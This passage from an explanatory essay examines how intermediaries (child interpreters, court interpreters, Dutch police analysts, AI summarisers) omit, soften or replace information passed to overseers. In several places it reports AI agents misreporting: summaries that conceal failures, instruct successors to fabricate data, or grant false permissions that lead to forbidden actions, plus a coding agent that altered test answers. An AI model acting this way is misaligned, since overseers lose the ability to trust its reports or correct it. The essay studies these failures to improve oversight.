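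Chu then replayed the successors' work with different versions of the summaries. In two sets of replays, successors took forbidden actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, in 7 when neutral filler replaced the false permission, and in none when they had the full history. The effect was smaller in a later set, where successors took forbidden actions in 17 of 48 runs with the original summaries, 11 with filler, and 4 with the full history.

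Omission also explains much of the trouble with unsupported restrictions. Most of those in the new tasks arose after an agent asked for permission to publish in the wrong place, or made a similar request, and the system refused. The summary then stated that publishing needed approval. With that sentence removed, successors still asked for confirmation in 190 of 236 runs, compared with 197 before. When Chu put in the true permission, including where publishing was allowed, the number fell to 48. The missing permission therefore seems to have caused more of these requests than the false restriction did.

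A model can also use a summary to instruct its successor to leave things out. Chu cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries its models wrote during training included instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### What human readers have found

Most of these figures depend on AI checkers, and AI checkers are poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied medical notes of the kind that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. The researchers removed one fact from each accurate note and asked AI judges to score both versions against the transcript. Eight versions of the judge scored the note with the missing fact lower in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the damaged note contained an added or altered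 fact instead, they scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs.

Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because they leave no text for the judge to check. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact. Doctors in a separate experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to machines. People are not dependable either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small but important errors in displays of an agent's steps.

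Few direct measurements by human readers exist. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which people compared AI scribes' notes with the consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They were therefore the most common type of error, but these percentages don't measure how often a note lacks something a doctor would need. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave out facts that came up in the consultation. Doctors omit things too. In one public collection of clinician-written notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies with the transcripts.

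The closest measurement for summaries of what an AI agent did comes from Sumers and colleagues. Anthropic staff compared summaries of Claude's computer sessions with the originals and judged 98% of them sufficiently complete, far better than the other results in this section would suggest. The summariser had a written list of harms to look for, so it had to guess less about what was relevant, and it was describing another session's work rather than defending its own. But "sufficiently complete" included summaries with minor gaps, the raters worked for the company that built the system, and the published account, from February 2025, gives no sample size. None of the studies in this section tested whether giving an overseer the missing facts would change the overseer's decision.

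### Omissions with a common cause

Suppose the figure were much worse than 2%. An agent that answers customers for the online shop breaks company rules four times in one day. It pays a refund above its limit, opens a customer's file without a reason, promises a discount that doesn't exist and deletes a complaint. A summariser reports the day's work to the manager, and each violation has a 60% chance of reaching the summary. The manager will stop the agent after learning of even one violation.

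If the omissions are independent, like separate lapses of attention, the chance that the summary leaves out all four violations is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the manager sees at least one 97% of the time. Now suppose the omissions share a cause, such as a length limit that cuts the section on rule-breaking on 40% of days. The manager then sees all four violations or none, and learns that something is wrong only 60% of the time.

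| | Independent omissions | One common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of violations reported | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Chance that the manager sees at least one | 97% | 60% |
| Chance that the manager sees all four | 13% | 60% |

The two summarisers would score the same in an audit that measured only the average share of violations reported. The one with independent lapses is much better for deciding whether to stop the agent, but the other is better for someone who needs the full list, perhaps to compensate every affected customer.

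The common cause also makes a summary that lists no violations less reassuring. Suppose one day in ten contains four such violations, the other days contain none, and the summariser never invents any. If the summary lists no violations, the chance that the day contained four is 0.3% if omissions are independent and 4.3% if they share a cause.

Real omissions will usually fall between these extremes, but several of the causes described above tend to affect many facts at once. A summariser that doesn't recognise one kind of trick will miss every instance of it, and a model that has learned to leave out failures may leave out all of them. A second summary helps only if the causes of its omissions differ from those of the first. If the lapses are independent, it raises the chance of catching a single violation from 60% to 84%, but a second copy of a model with the same blind spot adds nothing.

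### Accounts of accounts

Omissions also accumulate when information passes through several intermediaries. A sub-agent may report to the main agent, which reports to a summarising model, which reports to the manager. Suppose the sub-agent has 100 relevant facts and each of the three reports includes 80% of the facts its author has. The main agent then receives 80, the summariser 64 and the manager about 51. Each intermediary could describe its own report as fairly complete, even though the manager is missing about half the facts.

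The 51% figure is based on each summariser dropping a fifth of the facts it receives. If all three judged relevance the same way, they would mostly leave out the same things, so the later ones would remove little and the manager would receive more, close to 80 facts. But the same kinds of fact would be missing every day.

Adding people or models to a chain can improve the work without improving the report that the overseer receives. When Smyth and colleagues required six of their models to use sub-agents, the agents covered more files. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, the agents still did not disclose the gap.

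Anthropic's monitoring system also has two stages. One model summarises each session, and a second condenses hundreds of those summaries into a report on a user's behaviour. The 98% figure applies only to the first stage. To check the second, staff started from the reports. When a report suggested a violation, they read the sessions it cited and a random sample of others. This exposes false alarms, but a violation that the report left out would not have prompted staff to read the sessions.

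## Softening: changes in force, certainty and blame

An account can include every relevant fact and still give the overseer the wrong idea of how serious the matter is. Hale's *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* recounts an exchange in which a daughter interprets for her father. He responds to an offer by telling her, in Italian, to tell the other man he's an idiot. She says in English that her father won't accept the offer. The other man learns the answer but not how angry the father is. The father notices the difference and scolds her for it.

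The daughter's version is an example of softening, like the account in which the coding agent had merely "updated" two tests. Hardening is the reverse, and gives a matter more force, seriousness or blame than the original did.

Politeness is softening only if it hides something the overseer needs. The daughter's version told the other man enough if he only wanted to know whether to look for another buyer, but he needed to know about the insult if he was about to come back with a slightly better offer. Rossato (2019), in *I skipped unnecessary details and got straight to the point!*, interviewed a woman who, at ten or eleven, had interpreted for her Albanian mother in Italy. When an official explained a tax form and added that she understood the family didn't speak Italian very well, the girl passed on only the part about the form. Her mother could fill it in just as well without the remark.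 A young Chinese man told Rossato that he had refused to translate a ticket officer's racist comments. That was also kind, but the person he was helping lost the chance to complain.

An account should be as certain as the original justifies. The coding agent's transcript leaves no doubt that the agent changed two expected answers, so a summary saying that it "may have adjusted some tests" would soften the finding. If half the transcript were missing and the rest only hinted at the change, "may have" would be right, and stating the change as fact would harden the finding. An intermediary that is unsure of its own reading should say that the doubt is its own, because the overseer could otherwise think the original was uncertain.

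Dropping a qualifier makes a claim more certain, which can make the situation sound better or worse. "The flaw may expose customers' data" becomes more alarming without "may", while "the system appears safe in the tests we ran" becomes more reassuring when shortened to "the system is safe".

### Children who interpret for their parents

Some of the most detailed evidence on softening and hardening comes from children who interpret for others. *Communication in child language brokering* (Angelelli and Ceccoli, 2023) defines this brokering as the translation and mediation that bilingual children and adolescents do for relatives, friends or other members of their community who don't speak the local language well. Children of immigrants often do this because they learn the language at school, usually faster than their parents. They interpret in surgeries, banks, shops and tax offices, and not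 only for their families. At an after-school centre in Italy, staff asked an eight-year-old girl to interpret for a boy who had just arrived from China and was ill.

In *Child language brokering in schools*, Cline, Crafter and Prokopiou surveyed 63 teachers in Britain and 25 people, mostly young adults, who had interpreted while at school. Of the former brokers, 60% had interpreted for their parents at least sometimes at primary school, and 88% at secondary school. Sixty percent had done so on a serious or sensitive matter, such as domestic violence, a health problem or dealings with the Home Office, which handles immigration.

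Most of the former brokers said they had worked in more than one way. Among them, 72% recognised themselves in a description of a child who translated word for word, 57% in one of a child who explained what the speaker was trying to say, and 54% in one of a child who gave a short version to save time. A third recognised themselves in a child who pretended to understand out of embarrassment.

A child who interprets at a parent-teacher conference relays a judgement of their own work to a parent who can't easily check the translation. Among the former brokers, 88% agreed that children might deliberately play down criticism, as did 77% of the teachers. But 67% of the former brokers and 51% of the teachers also agreed that children might fail to translate praise accurately because boasting feels wrong. These answers are about what children might do, so recordings would be needed to show what they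 actually did.

### How four children reported on themselves

*The Construction of Moral and Social Identity in Immigrant Children's Narratives-in-translation* (García Sánchez and Orellana, 2006) uses recordings of 11 parent-teacher conferences that Orellana taped over two years in a community near Chicago. Four children, aged roughly nine to thirteen, interpreted between their English-speaking teachers and their Spanish-speaking mothers, who came from the Mexican state of Guanajuato. The analysis concentrates on seven stories that the teachers told about the children, most of them about a problem such as poor test results.

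The teachers themselves softened these problems. They spoke of "the need to elaborate" instead of saying that a boy's reports were too short, and they put praise before and after the criticism. When the children translated, they left out most of the praise or reduced it to *voy bien*, "I'm doing well". They also made the criticism harsher and took responsibility for problems that the teachers had been careful not to blame on them.

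| What the teacher told the parent or child | What the child said in Spanish |
| --- | --- |
| María pays attention most of the time | She pays attention sometimes |
| Nova will do better on tests as his English improves | His test results are low because his English isn't good enough |
| Miguel's test scores need to come up, and he can do better | He can do better on the tests and pay more attention |

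The children didn't make everything sound worse. They almost always passed on the teachers' hopeful predictions, such as that a child could get As. They also occasionally defended themselves. When María's mother concluded that María talked a lot in class, María told her it was only a little. Miguel turned "you got a C" into "she gave me that grade", which shifted some of the responsibility to the teacher.

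One of María's conferences shows how hardening can change the advice a parent receives. Orellana reports in *Immigrant Youth as Linguistic and Cultural Brokers in Parent-School Interactions* that the teacher, Ms Salinger, gave María a 2 for accuracy in reading English, explained that this was "just because you're working towards that" and said María was doing a great job. María told her mother that she had got a 2, had to practise more and that there were things she didn't know. Her mother agreed, saying "Practicar, practicar."

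María then asked Ms Salinger whether she should practise more. "No, no, no, not practice more," the teacher replied, and explained that María was behind many of her classmates because she was still learning English. María began to pass this on but started to say "practising" again, and her mother gently suggested a better word, "beginning". María still told her mother that she needed to practise.

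María gave her mother the correct score, but she turned Ms Salinger's description of a normal stage in learning a language into a shortcoming that she had to work to correct. If her mother had acted on this version, she might have made María do extra drills at home, which the teacher had not recommended.

Intermediaries do not always flatter themselves. María controlled most of what her mother learned from the teacher and had an obvious reason to look good, yet she made herself look worse. If her mother had assumed that María was hiding some of the criticism and had therefore judged her more harshly, the correction would have moved her mother's opinion further from the teacher's.

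### Why the children were so hard on themselves

García Sánchez and Orellana consider several explanations. Self-praise is awkward in many everyday conversations, and the children's families may have valued modesty especially highly. A limited Spanish vocabulary could explain why the children turned "wonderful" into "well", but not why they left out words such as "very", which they used elsewhere.

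Teachers used praise partly to introduce a problem and cushion it, so a child who left the praise out may have been passing on what the teacher most wanted the parent to hear. If so, some of the apparent hardening came from leaving out the teacher's own softening. This explanation can't account for all of the hardening, because when María brought up practice, Ms Salinger said she had meant something else.

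Mr Jonas, an administrator who took over the interpreting from María partway through a later conference, did much the same. Ms Salinger said that María was doing marvellously and kept up with all her homework. Mr Jonas told the mother that María was doing very well, but added that she did badly when she didn't pay attention. Later he said that the mother could make sure María did her homework. He had no reason to be modest on María's behalf. Orellana asks whether assumptions about immigrant families influenced him, and one man's behaviour can't settle that question. But it does suggest that an intermediary with no personal stake in a good report can still turn it into a list of things to improve.

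Leaving out a cause can also shift the blame. Eleven-year-old Estela sometimes cried over her homework, and her mother told the teacher, Mr Vick, that this happened when the computer didn't work or the library didn't have the right book. Estela translated only that she was disappointed and cried when homework was due the next day. Mr Vick offered his own explanation, that her parents didn't speak English and couldn't help her. He meant to be kind, but her mother became increasingly upset. What Estela passed on was true, but leaving out the cause made a lack of working computers and books look like a problem with her and her family.

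The recordings come from four children in one community, with a researcher present, and most of the teachers' reports were good. A child facing expulsion has far more to gain by softening a teacher's criticism, and the former brokers who expected children to play down criticism may have had such cases in mind. The findings still show that an overseer can't tell which way an account is distorted from what the intermediary stands to gain alone.

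### Passing on bad news

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Rosen and Tesser described what they called the MUM effect, the tendency to keep "mum" about unpleasant messages. They asked students to tell another participant to phone home, where there was either good or bad news. The students were more likely to say which kind of news it was when it was good. A participant told only to call home would not know that the call was urgent.

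Bond and Anderson (1987) tested a possible reason in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*. Students had to tell another student the result of an intelligence test. They took longer to report a failure than a success, but only when the other student could see them. This suggests that the reluctance had more to do with how the messenger appeared than with private discomfort. It may also help reconcile these experiments with María's behaviour. A messenger who seems cheerful about another person's failure looks callous, and a child who repeats her own praise looks boastful, so both may be trying to make a decent impression.

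In the Australian cancer clinics, 32 patients had an interpreter for at least one of their first two consultations. The researchers judged 65% of professional interpreters' renditions to be equivalent to the original, compared with 50% of relatives' renditions. They reported this difference as statistically significant, with a 2% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, but then wrote that the type of interpreter made no significant difference to equivalence. The second statement may have been meant to describe the consequences of the changes. According to JONS's *Lost in Translation?* (2017), Phyllis Butow, one of the researchers, later told a conference that professionals conveyed more information than family and friends did. The evidence therefore favours professional interpreters, but using one does not guarantee accuracy.

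Of the renditions that weren't equivalent, 70% made no difference or helped. Another 10% could have caused a misunderstanding, 5% sounded more authoritarian than the original, and 3% sounded more certain. The changes of tone that the researchers counted therefore hardened the original, and they were rare. If about 40% of all renditions weren't equivalent, about 2% of the total sounded more authoritarian and about 1.2% sounded more certain.

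Some of the changes in wording were small. JONS gives the example of a doctor who said, "You must take the tablets every day for them to work." The interpreter left out the last four words, so the patient heard an order without the reason for it. Softening could be more dangerous. Another doctor told a patient that she had stage IIIA lung cancer, and the interpreter called it "initial stage". The patient still knew that she had cancer, but could easily have thought that it was at an early stage. (Some relatives asked interpreters to hide a prognosis, which is deliberate slanting and a different problem.)

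### How interpreters change a witness's credibility

Courts provide a better test of tone, because jurors judge a witness partly by manner and lawyers word their questions to put pressure on witnesses. In one trial, a lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked in Spanish whether the witness had made a report, which turned a challenge into a request for information. Berk-Seligson studied 504 leading questions and found that the interpreter had changed the force of about half, sometimes making them more leading and sometimes less. Hale found that 13 interpreters in Australia left out endings such as "did you not?" 52% of the time. The interpreters may have wanted to save time or not realised that the endings mattered. Spanish also has no exact equivalent for some of them.

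Interpreters alter the answers too. When a witness said in Spanish, "It's a small house," the interpreter began the translation with "Well". Such words matter because mock jurors (participants in a simulated trial) tend to find a witness less credible and less intelligent if the testimony is full of hesitations and hedges. Berk-Seligson played interpreted testimony to mock jurors, who judged the witness more negatively if the interpreter kept the hedges than if the interpreter removed them. Jurors who understood Spanish showed no significant difference, perhaps because they were listening to the witness. Politeness can have the opposite effect. The Open University describes an interpreter turning "No" into "No, sir", and notes that mock jurors viewed witnesses who used such terms more favourably.

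Hale had Spanish speakers rate four witnesses' original testimony and English speakers rate different interpretations of it. A polished version, without hesitations and hedges, received the best ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four original court interpreters had also improved their witness's ratings, and one had made them worse. A version that copied the witnesses' manner as closely as possible received almost the same ratings as the Spanish testimony.

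Hale's comparison comes close to measuring fidelity directly. The experiment was small and covered one pair of languages, but it shows that intermediaries can preserve force if they try, so tone isn't bound to get lost in translation. In a more recent mock trial, listeners who heard a hesitant interpretation trusted the defendant less and recommended harsher sentences on average, so changes in tone can affect decisions as well as impressions.

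Jurors are badly placed to notice these changes. In simulated trials in Sydney, trained assessors gave four Mandarin interpreters higher marks than four Spanish ones, averaging 75% compared with 64%. Yet the jurors, nearly all of whom understood neither language, had more doubts about the Mandarin interpreters' accuracy. That difference in doubt disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well the interpreters spoke English. Eight interpreters are too few to show much about the two languages, but the jurors seem to have treated fluent English as a sign of accuracy. Overseers who read well-written summaries could easily make the same mistake.

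### Lost qualifiers in AI summaries

A language model's summary can read fluently whether or not it preserves the limits of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might drop a limit on who took part, change "was effective" in one trial to "is effective", or turn a description into a recommendation.

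Most of the models often overgeneralised. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, between 26% and 73% of summaries did so. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for the models than for human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exact rates may no longer apply, but the experiment shows that more capable models don't necessarily write more careful summaries.

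The same change would matter in a report on an AI system. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 200 times and never sees it delete a log to hide a mistake. "The agent did not delete logs in 200 test runs" is accurate. "The agent does not delete logs" claims more, though it sounds like the same finding. An agent that deleted logs in 1.5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 runs without doing so. If a company then ran it 10,000 times a day, it could delete logs about 150 times a day. An overseer who knows the number of tests can work this out and ask for more, but the summary omits that number and so gives them no reason to.

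Models also change the overall tone of what they summarise. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), the models' output changed the sentiment of the source, for example from negative to neutral, in more than a fifth of cases on average. People were also more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Buying a product is a much smaller decision than approving an AI system, and the experiment didn't use incident reports. It is still relevant because it measured whether the change in tone altered readers' decisions.

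### When half the serious incidents become minor

Softening can do great damage with few errors. Suppose the online shop's agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 100 are serious. A summarising model labels each one for the manager. It labels all 900 minor incidents correctly, but describes 50 of the serious ones as minor.

| | Reported as serious | Reported as minor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
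| Serious incidents | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Minor incidents | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model gets 95% of the labels right. Every "serious" report is correct, so a manager who investigates all of them will find no mistakes and may come to trust the model more. Only about 5% of "minor" reports describe serious incidents, but these are half of all the serious incidents, and the manager never hears that they were serious.

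Spot checks may not reveal the problem either. If the manager rereads the originals behind 20 randomly chosen "minor" reports, there is about a one-in-three chance that none will be serious. Rereading all 950 could still be worthwhile, because it would cost €190,000 at €200 each, while 50 missed incidents at €10,000 each would cost €500,000.

The damage comes from inconsistent labels. Suppose the model called every serious incident "minor" and every minor one "negligible". A manager who knew this could translate the labels back and lose nothing. But if the model softens only half of the serious incidents, "minor" covers both serious and minor incidents, and the manager can't tell them apart without going back to the originals.

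Inconsistent softening can also hide a trend. Suppose that the following year the number of serious incidents doubles to 200, but the model now describes three-quarters of them as minor. The manager would see 50 serious incidents in both years.

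## Substitution: when intermediaries give their own judgement instead

An overseer who receives a filtered or softened account still learns something about what the system did. Substitution may leave the overseer with only the intermediary's judgement, as the message "Do not release this version" did. The overseer can weigh that judgement as advice if the intermediary openly presents it as their own, but it becomes a problem if the overseer believes it comes from the system.

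That mistake can do harm even if the advice is good. Suppose an analyst who is meant to forward a fraud-detection model's warnings finds that only 40% of them are correct, so the analyst ignores them and writes better ones. The manager acts on 100 of the analyst's warnings, and 70 prove correct. The manager thinks they came from the model and concludes that the model is excellent and the analyst only forwards its output. To save money, the manager has the model send its warnings directly, and the share of correct warnings drops to 40%.

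### Predicting burglaries in the Netherlands

A well-documented case comes from the Dutch police. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2021), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied intelligence officers who passed a crime-prediction model's output to police managers. The fullest account is in Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021). Over 31 months, she spent 565 hours observing the officers, mainly in one department of about 15 people in a large city. She also conducted 33 interviews with the officers, the managers, the model's developers and patrol officers.

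The police's own data scientists built the model, called the Crime Anticipation System or CAS, to forecast where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and uses 47 variables for each one. Of these, 19 describe the population, such as the average house price, and 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The method is logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight learned from three years of records and adds up the results to get a score, *s*. The probability of a crime is then

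*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

Squares with a high enough probability appear in colour on a weekly map, for blocks of four hours.

Before CAS, the intelligence officers had searched databases for their colleagues, a low-status job that required no technical training. Evaluators from the police academy proposed that the officers also update the predictions, add information and explain the causes. The data scientists agreed, but one said that the officers didn't need to understand anything technical because "they just get the maps". The officers therefore had to explain predictions without knowing how the model produced them.

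### Messengers, interpreters and curators

Waardenburg describes three roles that the officers took on in turn. As messengers, they worked much as the conduit model requires. An officer opened 42 time blocks one by one for each of four types of crime and typed the predictions into a document. The officers left nothing out, since any prediction might come true, and they assumed the managers knew the reasons behind the predictions.

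The managers didn't know, and they made little use of the lists. One said that predictions were easy to ignore if they were too broad, and that he wanted something more concrete. The lead developer also wanted the officers to add more. He suggested, for example, that if a neighbourhood had a drug problem, the burglars might be addicts, who seldom prepare well, so perhaps the houses there had bad locks. Each step of this explanation is a guess that doesn't come from the model.

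The officers became interpreters and first tried to find the real reasons for the predictions. They asked the developers for a tool that would show which variables were behind each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three would help. The developers gave them a list of all the variables but didn't tell them which ones had mattered for a particular square, and maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning. An officer whom Waardenburg calls Fred explained that the right response depended on the reason. He could recommend patrols if a square was red because of many past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents had money, the police should warn them to protect their homes.

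The officers then looked for explanations in police records, and sometimes learned something about the model. They wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When people come home from work to find a break-in, the report gives a period such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS used only the start of that period. They suggested a different calculation, but the developers replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method.

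Other explanations had no known connection to the model. The officers mentioned outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or a suspect who had been active in the area. They also cut the average number of time blocks from 28 to five and the number of locations from 56 to two. They deleted the burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, although managers were most likely to learn something new from those predictions. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes two officers who were choosing between two familiar locations and two that had never come up before, and who picked the new ones so that patrol officers wouldn't get bored.

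The managers were pleased, and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries fell by 47% in a year, the station won a national award, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved from burglary to cybercrime. Even if the advice did help, much of it came from the officers by then.

In the last stage, the officers became curators and chose for themselves what the managers should see. They now trusted the police records more than CAS, and the head of their department told them that human intelligence was by definition smarter. At their request, the local IT desk built a tool in Excel for labelling and searching crime reports. It could not make predictions, but the officers could see how it calculated past patterns. They used it to decide what the problem was, and sometimes checked CAS afterwards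 to see whether its output matched their conclusion.

The officers presented their advice to the managers on a single slide without a source. One slide recommended testing people in traffic for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations. The managers looked at their phones during the explanations and usually followed the recommendations. The head of the department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from the managers. The officers stopped mentioning CAS, and the managers never noticed the change. They went on assuming that CAS was behind the advice, so the officers did not have to lie.

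This probably happened in other offices too, because intelligence officers from around the country also spoke of the need to replace predictions when they met. Nobody measured whether the officers' advice was better than the model's, though it may well have been, since they used more sources than CAS and had learned a lot about police work. But the police could not learn from this city's results whether CAS worked, even though they used it at nearly all of their 168 stations.

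### Growing confidence in the algorithm

*Hotspots and Blind Spots*, which covers the first 23 months of the fieldwork, also reports that as the intelligence officers put more of their own judgement into the advice, patrol officers became more convinced that the algorithm was objective and superior to human expertise. One said that a neighbourhood officer was "somehow subjective" and had his own agenda, while the data might point to something completely different. Another had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the machine must be "a monster".

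At a briefing in June 2018, this deference led the commander to override what patrol officers knew about a suspect. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and an intelligence officer had searched the police databases for a suspect and added him to the slide by hand. Several patrol officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the discussion ended.

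The commander was appealing to the department here, not the algorithm, but the two were hard to separate when a prediction and a hand-picked suspect appeared on the same slide. The researchers did not measure anyone's confidence over time, so the claim that it grew depends on their interviews and observations. The claim is plausible, though, because patrol officers who credit CAS with a colleague's useful suggestion have more reason to accept the next one without question.

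### Sepsis Watch

Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had a similar job, but there is no sign that they replaced the system's output with their own judgement. They used Sepsis Watch, a system designed to detect sepsis early. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped to develop the system, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, a neural network gives each adult patient in the emergency department a risk score. Nurses elsewhere in the hospital follow the patients on a tablet, where high-risk patients appear in red and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. A nurse phones the senior doctor about each of these patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat.

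The doctors did not see the tablet, so they depended on the call. Only about one in five red warnings was correct, and the hospital's staff had grown tired of an earlier automatic alert system. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that they had dismissed 63.4% of its alerts, while Sendak and colleagues give the figure as 86%.

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors about these calls. The nurses often discussed several patients in one call, avoided phoning before a change of shift and asked whether it was a good time. Some mentioned a detail from the patient's records to show that they had prepared. They also sometimes waited for more information in the records before calling, which used up some of the time an early warning was meant to save. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital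 deaths actually worked*, reports that the nurses made only one call a day. That would be a risky rule for a condition that can develop within hours, and it does not appear in Sandhu's interviews.

When doctors asked why a score was high, the nurses could not tell them. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the team, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". One doctor's theory was that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection, triggered the warnings, because a call would come about an hour after each order. If so, some of the warnings only told doctors what they already suspected.

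Elish and Watkins, who studied the project for the research institute Data & Society, call the nurses' efforts "repair work". A new system disrupts how people work together, and someone has to repair the damage before the system can work as intended. In this case, the disruption came from having nurses prompt senior doctors they had often never met. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook this work and undervalue the people who do it. Elish told Hao that if an algorithm can't provide reasons for its output, "you need to build trust in other ways".

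The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that the hospital has doubled its compliance with a protocol for treating sepsis within three hours. This before-and-after comparison provides little evidence about the risk scores. As everyone involved knew, the nurses also checked that patients received each part of the treatment, and the hospital's clinicians had thought that poor follow-up caused more failures than missed diagnoses did. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from these checks.

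### Does incomprehension lead to substitution?

Waardenburg argues that the Dutch officers ended up replacing the predictions because they could not understand how CAS produced them. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The intermediary cannot find out why the system produced its output.
2. Without the reasons, the intermediary cannot turn the output into something the overseer can use.
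3. The overseer will not accept the output as it is.
4. The intermediary still has to deliver something, and so delivers its own judgement.

The Dutch officers certainly never learned why a square turned red. Waardenburg attributes this to the amount of data and the number of predictions, which made the model opaque in practice even to its developers. But logistic regression is one of the easier methods to take apart, because the score is a sum. Here is an invented example for one square:

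| Part of the score | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value for an ordinary square | −5.0 |
| Recent burglaries | +1.8 |
| House prices | +0.7 |
| All other variables | +0.5 |
| Total | −2.0 |

A score of −2.0 means a probability of about 12%. Without the contribution from recent burglaries, the score would be −3.8 and the probability about 2%. This breakdown doesn't prove what causes burglaries, and the split between closely related variables can be somewhat arbitrary. But Fred could have learned from it whether a prediction came mainly from past crime or from the population figures, which he wanted to know. So the officers were ignorant partly because the developers didn't build the tool the officers had asked for. The obstacle at Duke was more serious, because nobody can break down a neural network's score so simply.

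Whether an intermediary needs the reasons depends on the decision. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors routinely use blood tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. Doctors know how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and they trust regulators to make sure it is reliable. Hospitals also treat sepsis much the same way whatever the cause, so a doctor can act on a warning that comes without reasons. Fred needed the reasons because the best response to a likely burglary depended on why it was likely.

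The managers ignored the first lists, which gave the predictions in their original form, and this seems to support the third step. But they later accepted a slide that gave no reasons and no source. They apparently wanted short, concrete advice and cared much less about an explanation. Nobody seems to have tried giving them a list of the five most likely times and places, which would also have been short.

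Even an intermediary facing all of these difficulties can say, "The model flagged this, I don't know why, and here is what I would do." The nurses at Duke did something close to that. They were told to call about every high-risk patient and were not allowed to diagnose, and the doctor could examine the patient and disagree. The Dutch officers, by contrast, had their own data, a boss who preferred not to tell the managers about the officers' methods, and managers who didn't ask, and giving advice also raised the officers' status.

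Not understanding the system put pressure on the Dutch officers, but that pressure led to hidden substitution only in combination with these other conditions. Understanding a system doesn't prevent substitution either, since an analyst who knows exactly how a model works may replace its output because they think it is wrong.

### When the intermediary is a language model

Waardenburg suggests that more opaque systems could make these effects larger. Neither the police study nor the Duke studies involved a language model, so applying their findings to one takes some guesswork. The biggest difference is that a language model can produce an explanation whenever someone asks, whether or not the explanation is true.

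Suppose the online shop's fraud model gives a refund request a risk score of 82 out of 100. The manager asks an AI assistant why the score is so high. The assistant has the score and the customer's record, but no information about how the fraud model works. It answers that the customer has asked for four refunds this month. That is a sensible reason to be suspicious, but the fraud model may not use refund history at all. The assistant has done what the Dutch officers did when they added the rehabilitation centre, and the manager may now believe something false about the fraud model.

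The Dutch officers at least knew they were guessing, and repeatedly asked the developers for the real reasons before giving up. A manager who gets a fluent answer immediately has no obvious reason to ask anyone else. If the system that made the decision is itself a language model, asking it doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones either.

The comparison with blood tests only partly applies. A manager can reasonably use an unexplained fraud score if someone has measured how often it is wrong. Those measurements don't cover the assistant's explanation, which could be false even when the score is right.

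A manager who wants a short, concrete recommendation will often get one from an assistant, just as the police managers did from their officers. The officers took a long time to go from listing predictions to replacing them with their own judgement, but an assistant can do it in its first reply. If the manager asks only whether to pay the refund, the assistant may read the customer's record, form its own view and answer "no" without using the fraud score. The manager could easily mistake that answer for the fraud model's output.

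## The intermediary's own interests

The Dutch intelligence officers gained status by giving their own advice, which may have influenced what they showed the managers. Many intermediaries stand to gain or lose from the overseer's decision, and this distorts their accounts in a particular direction.

Suppose 25 analysts rate the severity of an incident on a 100-point scale, and each is typically off by 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If their errors are independent, the average of their ratings will typically be off by only 2. But if all 25 lower their ratings by 10 points because they want the incident to look milder, the average will also be 10 points too low. Skill reduces an honest analyst's mistakes, but it helps an analyst with a stake in the rating find the omission or phrase that the overseer is least likely to question.

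An overseer can predict the direction of the distortion only by knowing what the intermediary wants. The children who played down their teachers' praise had an obvious reason to play it up. It is easier to guess what an auditor wants when the company being audited pays the fee.

### Advice from someone who wants a milder response

An overseer who knows that every report is 10 points too mild can correct for this by adding 10 points, unless the intermediary expects the correction. The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why the correction fails in that case.

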